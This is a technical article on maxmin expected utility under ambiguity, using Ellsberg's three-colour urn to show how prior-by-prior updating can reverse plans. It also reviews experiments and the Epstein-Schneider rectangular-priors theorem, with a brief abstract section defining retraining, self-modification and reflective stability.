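# Dynamic consistency of maxmin expected utility under retraining and self-modification

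## What maxmin expected utility and dynamic consistency mean

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between uncertain options when the chooser cannot settle on a single probability for each possibility. An agent that follows the rule, called a maxmin agent, has a set of probability distributions. It calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists use the rule to model people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. Dynamic consistency means that an agent still prefers its plan for a contingency once that contingency arrives. An agent with a single probability distribution is dynamically consistent if it updates by Bayes' rule. A maxmin agent often isn't, and may abandon a plan after hearing a message it knew it might hear.

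### Acts, utility and the worst case

Decision theorists describe an uncertain choice with a few standard parts. A state is a full description of the relevant facts, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. An act gives an outcome for every state, so that a bet, an insurance policy and a plan of action are all acts. A utility function u attaches a number to each outcome. If the agent also has a probability distribution p over the states, the expected utility of an act f is the probability-weighted average

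E_p[u(f)] = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Expected utility theory holds that the agent has one such p and ranks acts by this average. Ambiguity is uncertainty that the agent does not express by a single probability. A maxmin agent faced with ambiguity has a set of priors P, that is, a set of distributions that it uses before it learns anything. The set is closed, which guarantees that a lowest expected utility exists, and convex, so that it contains every average of two of its members. The agent gives the act f the value

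V(f) = min over p in P of E_p[u(f)].

If P has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility.

In 1950 Abraham Wald proposed a similar rule in statistics, under which a statistician without a prior distribution picks the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, pointed out that their rule becomes Wald's if P is read as the set of distributions that might be the true one. They meant the version that minimises loss. Leonard Savage had suggested minimising regret instead, which is the shortfall from the best the agent could have done, and his rule can rank acts differently.

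### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in a proportion the agent does not know. The agent can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. Daniel Ellsberg published this thought experiment in 1961 as an objection to expected utility theory. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) gives the agent a set of priors in which red has probability 1/3, blue has some probability b between 1/6 and 1/2, and green has the remaining 2/3 − b. This range for b corresponds to between 15 and 45 blue balls.

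Let a winning bet have utility 1 and a losing bet utility 0. Four bets matter.

| Bet | Utility if red, blue, green | Expected utility | Worst b | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0, 1, 0 | b | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1, 0, 1 | 1 − b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

The maxmin agent strictly prefers red to blue and blue-or-green to red-or-green. In both pairs it takes the bet with known odds. The urn's description alone allows any number of blue balls from 0 to 60. If the agent used that whole range, the value of the blue bet would fall to 0 and that of the red-or-green bet to 1/3, but both preferences would stay the same.

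No single prior yields both preferences. If an expected utility maximiser strictly prefers red to blue, then its P(red) exceeds its P(blue). If it also strictly prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green, then P(blue) + P(green) exceeds P(red) + P(green), so P(blue) exceeds P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The argument does not depend on P(red) being 1/3. Changing the utility function does not remove the contradiction, because the bets involve only two prizes.

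The second pair of bets is the first pair with green's payoff raised from 0 to 1 in both bets. For an agent with a single prior, this adds P(green) to the expected value of each bet, so their order cannot change. Savage made this a general axiom, the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same payoffs on some event, those payoffs should not affect their ranking. For the maxmin agent, the same change adds 1/6 to the value of the red bet and 1/2 to the value of the blue bet. The blue bet gains more because blue and green together have a known probability, although neither has one alone.

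People often choose in this way. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that experiments have confirmed the pattern Ellsberg predicted. They also obtain the four values in the table from Choquet expected utility, which replaces the probability distribution with a function whose values for separate events need not sum to its value for their union. So the example alone does not show that maxmin is the right account of the pattern.

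More recent evidence shows that people vary a good deal. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided many budgets among three assets, each of which paid in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had probability 1/3 but not how the other two shared the remaining 2/3. The researchers scored each subject from 0 to 1 by how far the budgets must shrink before the choices fit a given theory, with 1 for a perfect fit. Under expected utility with equal probabilities, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9. Under a looser condition that allows several priors, 68.2 percent did. But a specific model of ambiguity aversion, which gives extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain states, did better for only 42.9 percent of subjects, while a model built on one uniform distribution did better for 44.8 percent. The average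 aversion to ambiguity was mild. Maxmin is therefore a fair candidate for describing some of these people, but not all of them.

### Two axioms that separate maxmin from expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences are equivalent to the formula for V. They worked with acts whose outcome in each state may be a lottery with known odds, which lets us mix two acts. In each state, the half-and-half mixture of f and g gives a fair coin toss between f's outcome and g's outcome. Their 1989 journal version has six axioms. Expected utility also assumes four of them: the agent can rank all acts, and does so transitively; its preferences have no jumps; an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall; and the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

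Expected utility theory adds the independence axiom, which requires that an agent who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any act h. Certainty independence requires this only when h is a constant act, one that yields the same thing in every state.

The urn example shows what the weaker axiom permits. The agent prefers red (1/3) to blue (1/6). Mixing each bet half-and-half with a constant act of utility c gives values of 1/6 + c/2 and 1/12 + c/2, which preserves the order. Mixing each bet half-and-half with the bet on green reverses it. The red-green mixture has utilities (1/2, 0, 1/2) and value 1/4, while the blue-green mixture has utilities (0, 1/2, 1/2) and value 1/3. The bet on green hedges the bet on blue, because green is more likely when blue is less likely, but it does not hedge the bet on red, and a constant act cannot hedge either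 bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler objected to full independence because it ignores hedging, and added that a person can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one.

An agent that dislikes hedging can also satisfy certainty independence. Uncertainty aversion rules out such an agent by requiring that any mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. The maxmin agent values the bets on blue and on green at 1/6 each, and their half-and-half mixture at 1/3. The mixture is worth more because if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, its chance of winning is half of b plus half of 2/3 − b, which is 1/3 for every composition of the urn.

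Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the axioms hold exactly when some utility function u and some closed, convex set P of priors represent the preferences by the maxmin formula. The set P is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The proof that the formula implies the axioms is short. Adding a constant to an act raises its expected utility by the same amount under every prior, so the minimum rises by that amount too. The minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums, which gives uncertainty aversion. To prove the converse, they used a separation theorem from geometry to show that each act has a probability distribution under which its expected utility equals its value V and every other act's expected utility is at least its own value V. They built P from these distributions.

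The set P therefore comes from the agent's preferences. It may differ from the list of hypotheses the agent would give if asked what the urn might contain, as Epstein and Schneider also noted. If one restores full independence in place of the two special axioms, P shrinks to a single prior.

### Preferences before and after information

So far the agent has made one choice and then seen the result. Now suppose that it learns something in between. Its information schedule is its account of what it may learn and when. Formally, the schedule is a sequence of partitions of the states, which the technical papers call a filtration. Each partition sorts the states into groups, or cells, that the agent can tell apart at that time, and each is finer than the one before. In Epstein and Schneider's schedule for the urn, the agent knows nothing about the drawn ball at time 0, learns whether it is green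 at time 1, and learns its colour at time 2. The partition at time 1 therefore has two cells, {red, blue} and {green}.

When the agent learns that an event E has occurred, it needs new beliefs. Prior-by-prior updating, also known as full Bayesian updating, applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and keeps all the results:

P_E = { p(· | E) : p in P }.

The formula is well defined if every prior gives E a positive probability. In the urn example, every prior gives "not green" a probability of at least 1/2, so the condition holds. Prior-by-prior updating is a natural extension of Bayes' rule, but there are other update rules, and Epstein and Schneider noted that theorists had not agreed on how to update a set of priors.

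Two requirements connect the agent's preferences before and after the message. The first, consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical theory of that name), requires that a choice after E ignore what would have happened had E not occurred. Once a consequentialist agent learns that the ball is not green, it no longer cares whether green would have paid 0 or 1. Epstein and Schneider built this into their first axiom, under which two plans that continue identically from the present point are equally good at that point, even if they differ on branches the agent can no longer reach.

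An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences over contingent plans beforehand agree with its preferences once a contingency has arrived. In the version that Machina and Siniscalchi give, if the agent would weakly prefer plan f to plan g both after learning E and after learning that E is false, it must weakly prefer f to g now. If either later preference is strict, the present one must be too, provided that the agent does not disregard the corresponding event as impossible. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives a condition that is easier to satisfy because it applies only to the plan the agent chose. If g was the best available plan at the outset, then after learning E the agent must still find g at least as good as any available plan that differs from it only within E.

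*Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) lists the usual reasons for wanting dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent agent is safe from a Dutch book, a series of bets that it accepts one by one and that together lose for certain. Information never has negative value for it. It can also plan by backward induction, solving the last choice first and working back to the present, and arrive at the same plan that looked best from the start. Epstein and Schneider stress a modelling reason as well. If an agent's earlier and later preferences conflict, they do not determine what it will do until one adds an assumption about which preferences it acts on. These reasons do not show that a reasonable agent must be dynamically consistent in every case, and Epstein and Schneider themselves describe the requirement as problematic in the case of the urn.

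### Why one prior and Bayes' rule are enough

For an agent with a single prior p, both requirements hold at once. The law of iterated expectations states that an overall average is the average of the conditional averages:

E_p[u(f)] = p(E) · E_p[u(f) | E] + p(not E) · E_p[u(f) | not E].

Take two plans f and g that differ only within E. Their second terms are equal. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

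E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)] = p(E) · ( E_p[u(f) | E] − E_p[u(g) | E] ).

Since p(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the agent prefers f beforehand exactly when it prefers f after learning E. The conditional averages involve only the states in E, so consequentialism also holds.

For instance, suppose the agent assigns probability 1/4 to blue and therefore 5/12 to green. Beforehand, it values the bet on red 1/12 more than the bet on blue, and the bet on red-or-green 1/12 more than the bet on blue-or-green. When it learns that the ball is not green, an event of probability 7/12, the probability of red rises to 4/7 and that of blue to 3/7. The gap is now 1/7, which is 1/12 divided by 7/12. The agent still wants to bet on red, as it planned, whether or not green would have paid.

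Conversely, Hanany and Klibanoff show that an expected utility maximiser that moves to a new distribution after each event is dynamically consistent only if each new distribution is the Bayesian update. To see why, let A be an event inside E, and let the agent compare a bet that has utility 1 on A and 0 on the rest of E with a sure utility of c throughout E, where both have the same payoff outside E. Before learning whether E occurs, the agent is indifferent when c equals p(A)/p(E). If it later gave A any other probability, it would be indifferent at a different c, and its plan and later choice would conflict for values of c between the two.

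The subtraction can fail with a set of priors, because the worst prior for f may not be the worst for g, and either may stop being the worst once the agent considers only E. In the urn, the red-or-green bet is worth least when half of the balls are blue, while the blue-or-green bet is worth the same under all priors. A maxmin agent that updates prior by prior can therefore reverse its plan after a message it expected, unless its set of priors has a structure that Epstein and Schneider call rectangular.

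### Learning, retraining and self-modification

Dynamic consistency and consequentialism, as defined above, concern an agent that learns an event in its own information schedule. The states, the set of priors and the decision rule stay fixed, and the agent learns only which cell of the partition it is in.

Retraining is a change in the agent's beliefs caused by a training process, and it may or may not amount to Bayesian updating. Suppose that, before anyone draws a ball, retraining changes the agent's probability range for blue from [1/6, 1/2] to [2/5, 1/2]. The agent now values the bet on blue at 2/5 and prefers it to the bet on red. Prior-by-prior updating on an event about the ball's colour could not have produced this change, because conditioning on such an event either rules out a colour or leaves the set of priors unchanged. If each state also specifies how the training turns out,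 training results become events that the agent can anticipate, and one can ask whether its new beliefs are the ones that Bayes' rule would have given. Otherwise, the axioms for anticipated events place no condition on the change.

An agent self-modifies when it chooses the rule, beliefs or policy by which its successor will act. In the urn example, an agent at time 0 might build a successor that bets on blue whenever the ball is not green, or one that has a single prior instead of a set of priors. This choice is itself an act, which the agent ranks by its current preferences, including its current set of priors. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it, given the choice, builds only successors that also use it.

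## How new information makes a maxmin agent reverse its plan

The only change needed to produce a reversal in the three-colour urn is that the agent learns something about the ball between making its plan and carrying it out. In Epstein and Schneider's schedule, the agent learns at time 1 only whether the ball is green.

### The urn with a message before the choice

After the message, the agent must choose between the bet on red-or-green and the bet on blue-or-green. Both bets win if the ball is green, so the choice matters only if the ball is red or blue. A plan therefore only needs to specify which bet the agent will choose after hearing "not green".

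Beforehand the agent values blue-or-green at 2/3 and red-or-green at 1/2, so it plans to back blue. Now suppose that it hears "not green". A prior that gives blue the probability b gave this message the probability 1/3 + b, and Bayes' rule yields

P(red | not green) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

P(blue | not green) = b / (1/3 + b).

Counting balls gives the same result. If the urn contains 15 blue balls, 45 of its balls are not green, and 30 of those are red, so red has probability 2/3 after the message "not green". If it contains 45 blue balls, 75 are not green, and red has probability 2/5. Prior-by-prior updating keeps these values and everything in between, so the probability of red now ranges from 2/5 to 2/3, and that of blue from 1/3 to 3/5. The agent values each bet at its lowest probability of winning, which is 2/5 for red-or-green and 1/3 for blue-or-green, so it chooses red-or-green, against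 its plan. If the message had been "green", both bets would have been certain to win and the agent would have been indifferent.

At time 0, the agent prefers blue-or-green, even though it could work out that it will not strictly prefer that bet after either message and will strictly prefer the other bet after one of them. Dynamic consistency forbids this combination of preferences.

The table gives the expected utility of each bet under three of the agent's priors.

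| Prior | Red-or-green, before | Blue-or-green, before | Red-or-green, after "not green" | Blue-or-green, after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| b = 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b = 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Lowest over the whole set | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

None of the three priors produces a reversal by itself, and neither would any other single prior. The reversal appears only in the bottom row, where the agent takes the minimum for each bet separately.

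Before the message, blue-or-green has the same value under every prior because green's probability offsets blue's. For instance, when b = 1/6, the ball is green half the time and the bet always wins. The other half of the time the bet wins with probability 1/3, so its total probability of winning is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3. The message "not green" removes the offset. The bet is then on blue alone, and the agent values it at the worst b, which is 1/6. Red-or-green has no such offset, and its worst case is b = 1/2 both before and after the message.

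Epstein and Schneider attribute the problem to bets whose payoffs the next message does not settle. Learning whether the ball is green does not settle either bet, because a ball that is not green may be red or blue. A bet on green alone would cause no problem, because the message would settle it.

A reversal can leave the agent worse off than if it had not traded, whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose the agent starts with red-or-green, and a trader offers to exchange this for blue-or-green at a fee of 1/10 in utility. The agent accepts, because 2/3 − 1/10 is more than 1/2. If the ball is not green, the trader offers to change the bets back for another 1/20. The agent accepts again, because 2/5 − 1/20 is more than 1/3. It now has its original bet and has lost 3/20 in utility. If the ball is green, either bet wins, but the agent has lost 1/10. This assumes that the agent judges each offer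 without considering the next. An agent that predicted the second trade could refuse the first.

The exact range for b matters little. If b could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest probabilities after "not green" would be 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and the agent would abandon the same plan. A lopsided range can shift the reversal to the other pair of bets, red against blue, where green pays nothing. If b lies between 3/10 and 1/2, the agent initially values the bet on red at 1/3 and the bet on blue at 3/10, so it plans to back red if green pays nothing. It still plans to back blue if green pays 1. After "not green", the lowest probability is 2/5 for red and 9/19, or about 0.47, for blue. The agent now backs blue in both cases, abandoning its plan to back red.

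Changing the update rule has a similar effect. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the message the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. With the original range, "not green" was most likely at b = 1/2, so the agent assigns probability 2/5 to red and 3/5 to blue. It then backs blue whether green pays 1 or nothing, which follows its plan in the first case but reverses its plan to back red in the second. Hanany and Klibanoff found that every update rule in the earlier literature on maxmin makes the agent reverse at least one of the two plans.

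### The general conflict

*Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) derives the conflict for a similar urn from the agent's preferences alone, so these failures have a more basic source than sets of priors. The premises for the urn used here are as follows.

- The agent's preferences are sensitive to ambiguity. Before any message, it strictly prefers red to blue and strictly prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green.
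- The agent is a consequentialist. After "not green", it ranks red-or-green against blue-or-green just as it ranks red against blue, because green's payoff no longer matters. After "green", it is indifferent within each pair.
- The agent is dynamically consistent. If it finds one bet at least as good as another after either message, it finds that bet at least as good beforehand.
- Dynamic consistency holds under every information schedule, which includes the one that reveals whether the ball is green.

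After "not green", the agent must find red at least as good as blue or blue at least as good as red. If red is at least as good, then by consequentialism red-or-green is at least as good as blue-or-green. These two bets tie after "green", so dynamic consistency makes red-or-green at least as good beforehand, but the agent strictly prefers blue-or-green. If instead blue is at least as good as red, dynamic consistency makes blue at least as good beforehand, because neither bet pays after "green" and so they tie. But the agent strictly prefers red. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no agent satisfies all the premises.

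Galanis separates two conditions that many authors combine under the name consequentialism. The first is that two bets are equally good after a message if they pay the same in every state that remains possible. The second is that the agent's ranking after a message does not depend on its earlier choice or on the options it had then. The proof uses both. An agent that satisfied only the first would ignore green's payoff within each problem, but it could still bet on red in one problem and blue in the other because it remembers which problem it is in.

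An agent that is indifferent between red and blue after "not green" has no strict reason to break either plan, so it satisfies Hanany and Klibanoff's weaker condition, which requires only that the chosen plan remain among the best. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to show that a conflict can still arise. In the present urn, suppose the agent can also choose a sure 11/20 if the ball is not green, with green paying the same as on the other bets. Beforehand, this option is worth 11/40 when green pays nothing and 5/8 when green pays 1. The planned bets are worth more, at 1/3 and 2/3, so the plans do not change. To carry them out, however, the agent must give red a probability of at least 11/20 throughout its updated set in one problem, and blue at least 11/20 throughout the set in the other. The same updated set cannot meet both requirements, because the two probabilities sum to 1 after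 "not green".

The premises together amount to Savage's sure-thing principle. Let f and g be two plans that differ only within an event E, and change the payoff they share outside E. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank f and g the same way before and after learning E. Consequentialism requires that the change not affect the ranking after E, so by dynamic consistency it cannot affect the ranking beforehand either. An agent that satisfies these requirements for every event E therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's pattern violates.

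*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) replaces the sure-thing principle in Savage's axioms with dynamic consistency and shows that the agent must then rank bets by a single probability distribution. The agent need not maximise expected utility, but ranking bets this way is enough to rule out Ellsberg's pattern. *Revisiting Savage in a Conditional World* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from weak axioms about preferences before and after information arrives.

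These theorems require enough states for an informative message to leave the true state uncertain. With only two states, any informative message would reveal the true one, so a maxmin agent could have many priors without ever reversing a plan.

They also require dynamic consistency under every information schedule. In the urn, suppose the message reveals whether the ball is red. Every prior gives red a probability of 1/3, so a common payoff of r on red adds r/3 to the value of any plan and cannot change how two plans compare. If the ball is not red, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of blue and green by 3/2 under every prior, so the agent ranks the two plans as it did before. Under this schedule the maxmin agent is averse to ambiguity, consequentialist and dynamically consistent, with the same set of priors that leads it to reverse its plan when the message is about green.

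Galanis also splits dynamic consistency into two directions. The forward direction requires that a plan the agent prefers now stay preferred after the message, and the backward direction requires that a plan it will prefer after the message already be preferred now. The proof above uses only the backward direction. For a broad class of preferences over money, Galanis proves that this direction holds exactly when the agent never prefers less information to more. In the urn, if the agent doesn't hear the message, it keeps blue-or-green, which it values at 2/3. If it hears the message, it ends up with red-or-green, which it values at 1/2 before the message arrives, so it has a reason to pay to avoid the message.

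### Which premise each escape rejects

An agent can avoid reversing its plan by using a single prior, but it then loses its sensitivity to ambiguity, which is the reason for using maxmin. The other ways to avoid reversal keep some form of that sensitivity and reject a different premise.

Epstein and Schneider solve this by enlarging the set of priors to fit a given information schedule. This makes the agent consequentialist and dynamically consistent under that schedule, but not under every other schedule. Another drawback is that, in the urn example, an agent with the larger set no longer prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green at time 0.

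Hanany and Klibanoff instead reject consequentialism. How their agent updates its beliefs depends on the choice problem and its plan, so the payoff it would have received on green can affect what it does after learning "not green". Mark Machina had argued in 1989 that an agent without expected utility preferences should give up consequentialism.

Siniscalchi (2011) rejects dynamic consistency. The agent's preferences may change when the message arrives, and it plans around the choices it expects to make later.

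Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, gives another argument against the premise about schedules. The proof assumes the agent expects exactly the messages the theorist has in mind. In Hill's example, an investor in a drug company faces payoffs with the same structure as the urn bets and may learn whether a drug has performed badly. But she might equally expect a full report, a partial one or none. Suppose the agent in the urn example thinks it may hear "green", "not green" or nothing. Its initial choice between the two bets is then a plan both for hearing "not green" and for hearing nothing. It will prefer red-or-green if it hears "not green", but will still prefer blue-or-green if it hears nothing. Its present preference matches the second of these, which is enough for consistency on Hill's definition.

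Hill also proves that if a dynamically consistent agent expects exactly the theorist's messages, its set of priors must be essentially rectangular. He infers that an agent with Ellsberg's preferences must be expecting some other set of messages. But this inference assumes that the agent is dynamically consistent. An agent that uses the original set of priors, believes that it will hear only whether the ball is green, and updates prior by prior still reverses its plan. Hill's argument is more useful as a warning to theorists, who may see an inconsistency where the agent merely expected different information.

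### Which principle people give up

Several experiments have tested whether people who dislike ambiguity give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism. The results matter for models of human behaviour, but they cannot settle what an agent ought to do. The majority may be mistaken, and the reasons for and against each principle do not depend on how many people follow it.

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, showed 90 participants a bucket of 30 table-tennis balls. Ten were yellow, and the other 20 were blue or green in a proportion participants did not know. Yellow played the role of red in the urn above. Participants made Ellsberg's two choices, then made both again supposing that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid 4 euros. The researchers also asked how strongly participants preferred each option they chose, and excluded six who reported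 no preference at least once. Of the remaining 84, 46 were averse to ambiguity, 32 were neutral and 6 sought it.

Of the 84 participants, 77.4 percent satisfied consequentialism and 32.1 percent satisfied dynamic consistency. Among the 46 who were averse to ambiguity, 35 satisfied only consequentialism, 6 satisfied only dynamic consistency and 5 satisfied neither. Random answers would have satisfied consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time, so part of the gap comes from the design. But participants who were not neutral to ambiguity satisfied consequentialism more often than chance, at 79 percent, and dynamic consistency less often than chance, at 12 percent. The journal version, by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), reports the same pattern and finds it stronger among people averse to ambiguity.

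The experiment also gives some support to prior-by-prior updating as a description of how people update. Among the 35 ambiguity-averse participants who kept only consequentialism, 82.9 percent chose as this rule predicts after "not green", and 17.1 percent chose as maximum likelihood updating predicts.

The payment procedure weakens the main comparison. Participants knew that if the ball for a conditional question was green, the experimenters would draw again until they got another color, so the payoff on green could never affect what those questions paid. The two conditional questions offered the same bets in different words, and anyone who noticed this would answer both alike and count as a consequentialist. Each question also had its own draw, so no one was deciding whether to keep a bet already made on a particular ball.

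In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 participants in Rotterdam real information about a card that someone had already drawn. Participants could win 10 euros. The researchers used one bag of 100 cards to measure attitudes to ambiguity. A second bag contained 200 cards, half with odd numbers and half with even ones. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, and the unknown proportion of blue to yellow was the same in both halves. Participants chose one colour to back if the drawn card's number was odd and one to back if it was even. They then learned whether it was odd or even and chose a colour again.

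As with the urn, the unknown numbers in this bag offset each other. If M of the odd cards are blue, then 67 − M of the even cards are yellow. Someone who bets on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards therefore has 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever M is, while betting on red for both gives only 66. Once the person learns that the card is odd, the even yellow cards no longer count, so the bet on blue has an unknown chance of winning, while red wins on exactly 33 of the 100 odd cards. A consequentialist who is averse enough to ambiguity should therefore plan to bet on blue and yellow, then switch to red after learning that the card is odd.

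Of the 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47 percent violated dynamic consistency and 26 percent violated consequentialism. The gap was wider among those who began with a combination of blue and yellow, of whom 17 (77 percent) switched to red after the message and only four kept to their plan. Only two of the ambiguity-neutral participants who began the same way switched to red.

The overall rate of dynamic consistency was 66.2 percent, twice that in the earlier experiment, but much of it came from the 43 people who chose red on both at the start. They had accepted a slightly lower chance of winning than they could have had. Bleichrodt and colleagues think many used red as a simple way to avoid ambiguity, which left them no reason to switch later. If such choices do not count as dynamic consistency, the rate falls to 38.9 percent overall and 17.6 percent among people averse to ambiguity.

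The stakes were small, since choosing red on both cost only about 5 cents in expected winnings. The test of consequentialism also compared choices about two bags that different people had filled, so it assumed that participants thought about both in the same way. Bleichrodt and colleagues nevertheless advise theorists who want a realistic model to give up dynamic consistency. They cite a 1998 result by Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker that maxmin is the only ambiguity model that can keep both principles, and note that experiments have found little evidence that maxmin describes how people choose.

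Their participants did not know that they would choose a second time, so the switch to red shows that preferences changed, but not whether people would have foreseen the change and planned for it. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* also examined whether people foresee and plan for such changes. It sorted participants who departed from expected utility into resolute planners (who stick to their original plan), naive planners (who do not foresee that they will abandon it) and sophisticated planners (who take their later choices into account). The data rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants.

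## Rectangular sets of priors

The reversal in the urn example occurs because the probability of the message "not green" is linked to the probability of red after that message. In the original set of priors, b determines both. When b is 1/6, "not green" has probability 1/2 and red then has probability 2/3. When b is 1/2, these probabilities are 5/6 and 2/5. In a rectangular set, any probability for the message can occur with any later probability for red. Epstein and Schneider proved that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent under a given information schedule exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

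### Pasting priors together

Suppose the next message will tell the agent which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ is true. A prior then has two parts. Its marginal consists of the probabilities it gives to these events, and its conditionals are the distributions it yields once one of the events is known. Pasting combines the marginal of one prior with the conditionals of others. If m supplies the marginal and pᵢ supplies the conditional for Eᵢ, the pasted distribution gives a state s in Eᵢ the probability m(Eᵢ) · pᵢ(s | Eᵢ). A set of priors P is rectangular if

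P = { Σ m(Eᵢ) · pᵢ(· | Eᵢ), summed over i : m, p₁, …, pₙ in P }.

The right-hand side always includes P, since m and all the pᵢ may be the same prior, so P fails the test only if it leaves out a prior that the right-hand side includes. If the schedule has several messages, the same condition applies at every date and in every cell, with m covering only the next message.

The original set for the urn is not rectangular. The prior with b = 1/6 gives "not green" probability 1/2, and the prior with b = 1/2 gives red probability 2/5 conditional on "not green". Pasting that marginal and conditional together gives red 1/5, blue 3/10 and green 1/2, which corresponds to an urn with 18 red balls, whereas every prior in the original set has 30. Pasting the other way round gives red 5/9, blue 5/18 and green 1/6, or 50 red balls.

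A graph shows where the name comes from, with the probability of "not green" on one axis and the probability of red given "not green" on the other. The original priors form a curve between two opposite corners of a rectangle, and pasting fills in the rest of the rectangle.

### The Epstein-Schneider theorem

The theorem concerns an agent with a preference ordering at every point in one fixed information schedule of finite partitions. It assumes the following.

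- The agent is a consequentialist, and its preferences at any point depend only on what it has learned by then.
- Its preferences at every point satisfy the maxmin axioms.
- Its ranking of payoffs with known odds does not depend on the state or the date.
- It is dynamically consistent from each date to the next.
- It treats no event in the schedule as impossible at the outset. This is the full support condition, and it ensures that Bayes' rule applies to every prior after every message.

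These conditions all hold exactly when a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors with full support represents the agent's preferences and the agent updates that set prior by prior. The set is unique. If payoffs arrive at several dates, the agent sums their discounted utilities, using a constant discount factor that is also unique.

The theorem shows that agents who meet its conditions must update prior by prior. Epstein and Schneider derived this rule rather than assuming it, much as one derives Bayes' rule for an agent with a single prior. The older result is a special case, since a single prior is trivially rectangular. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same beliefs when the set is rectangular, because the priors that make the message most likely include every conditional available in the set.

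### Working backwards from the last choice

The proof also shows why rectangularity makes plans easy to compute. Let Vᵢ(f) be the value of act f after the agent learns Eᵢ, that is, its lowest conditional expected utility. For any set of priors that the agent updates prior by prior,

V(f) ≥ min over m in P of Σ m(Eᵢ) · Vᵢ(f).

The left side takes the marginal and all the conditionals from one prior, while the right side can take each from a different prior, so its minimum can be lower. If P is rectangular, it already contains every such combination and the two sides are equal. The agent can then solve its last choice first, record the value of each cell, and work backward using only its beliefs about the next message.

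Dynamic consistency follows. If f is worth at least as much as g in every cell, then f's average is at least as high as g's under every m, so f's lowest average is at least as high as g's. If f is also strictly better in some cell, full support makes it strictly better beforehand.

For the converse, suppose that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent, and let Qᵢ be the set of distributions it holds after learning Eᵢ, by whatever update rule. Replace f with an act that pays a constant worth Vᵢ(f) on each cell Eᵢ. The agent will be indifferent between the two acts after every message, so it is indifferent now. The new act's payoff depends only on the message, so its value is the lowest average of the Vᵢ(f) over the marginals in P. This is also the maxmin value of f over the set of distributions formed by pasting a marginal from P onto members of the Qᵢ. The pasted set and P therefore represent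 the same preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that only one set can do so, so the two sets are identical. Conditioning a pasted distribution on Eᵢ returns the member of Qᵢ used to form it, so each Qᵢ is the prior-by-prior update of P, and P is rectangular.

### What consistency costs in the urn

Every set of priors has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The hull for the urn consists of all priors that give "not green" a probability from 1/2 to 5/6 and red given "not green" a probability from 2/5 to 2/3, where the two probabilities vary independently.

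Backward induction values blue-or-green at 1 after "green" and 1/3 after "not green". The worst marginal assigns "green" probability 1/6, so the bet is worth 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 1/3 = 4/9. Red-or-green is also worth 1 after "green" but 2/5 after "not green", so it is worth 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 2/5 = 1/2. The table compares all four bets.

| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular hull |
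|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The agent now plans to take red-or-green and will still want it after hearing "not green". Enlarging the set of priors does not change the agent's beliefs after each message, so its later choices stay the same. It becomes consistent by changing its plan to match those choices, which means giving up one of Ellsberg's two preferences.

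No other rectangular set would preserve both. Let the probability of "not green" range from l to h, and the probability of red given "not green" range from q to r. The bet on red is then worth l · q and the bet on blue l · (1 − r). If green also pays 1, the bets are worth (1 − h) + h · q and (1 − h) + h · (1 − r). In both pairs, the agent prefers the bet with red exactly when q is greater than 1 − r, whatever the values of l and h.

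The agent is still averse to ambiguity, and in one respect more so than before. It values the bet on red at 1/5, although the chance of red is exactly 1/3 according to the description of the urn. It would therefore choose a lottery with a known 1/4 chance of winning over the bet on red.

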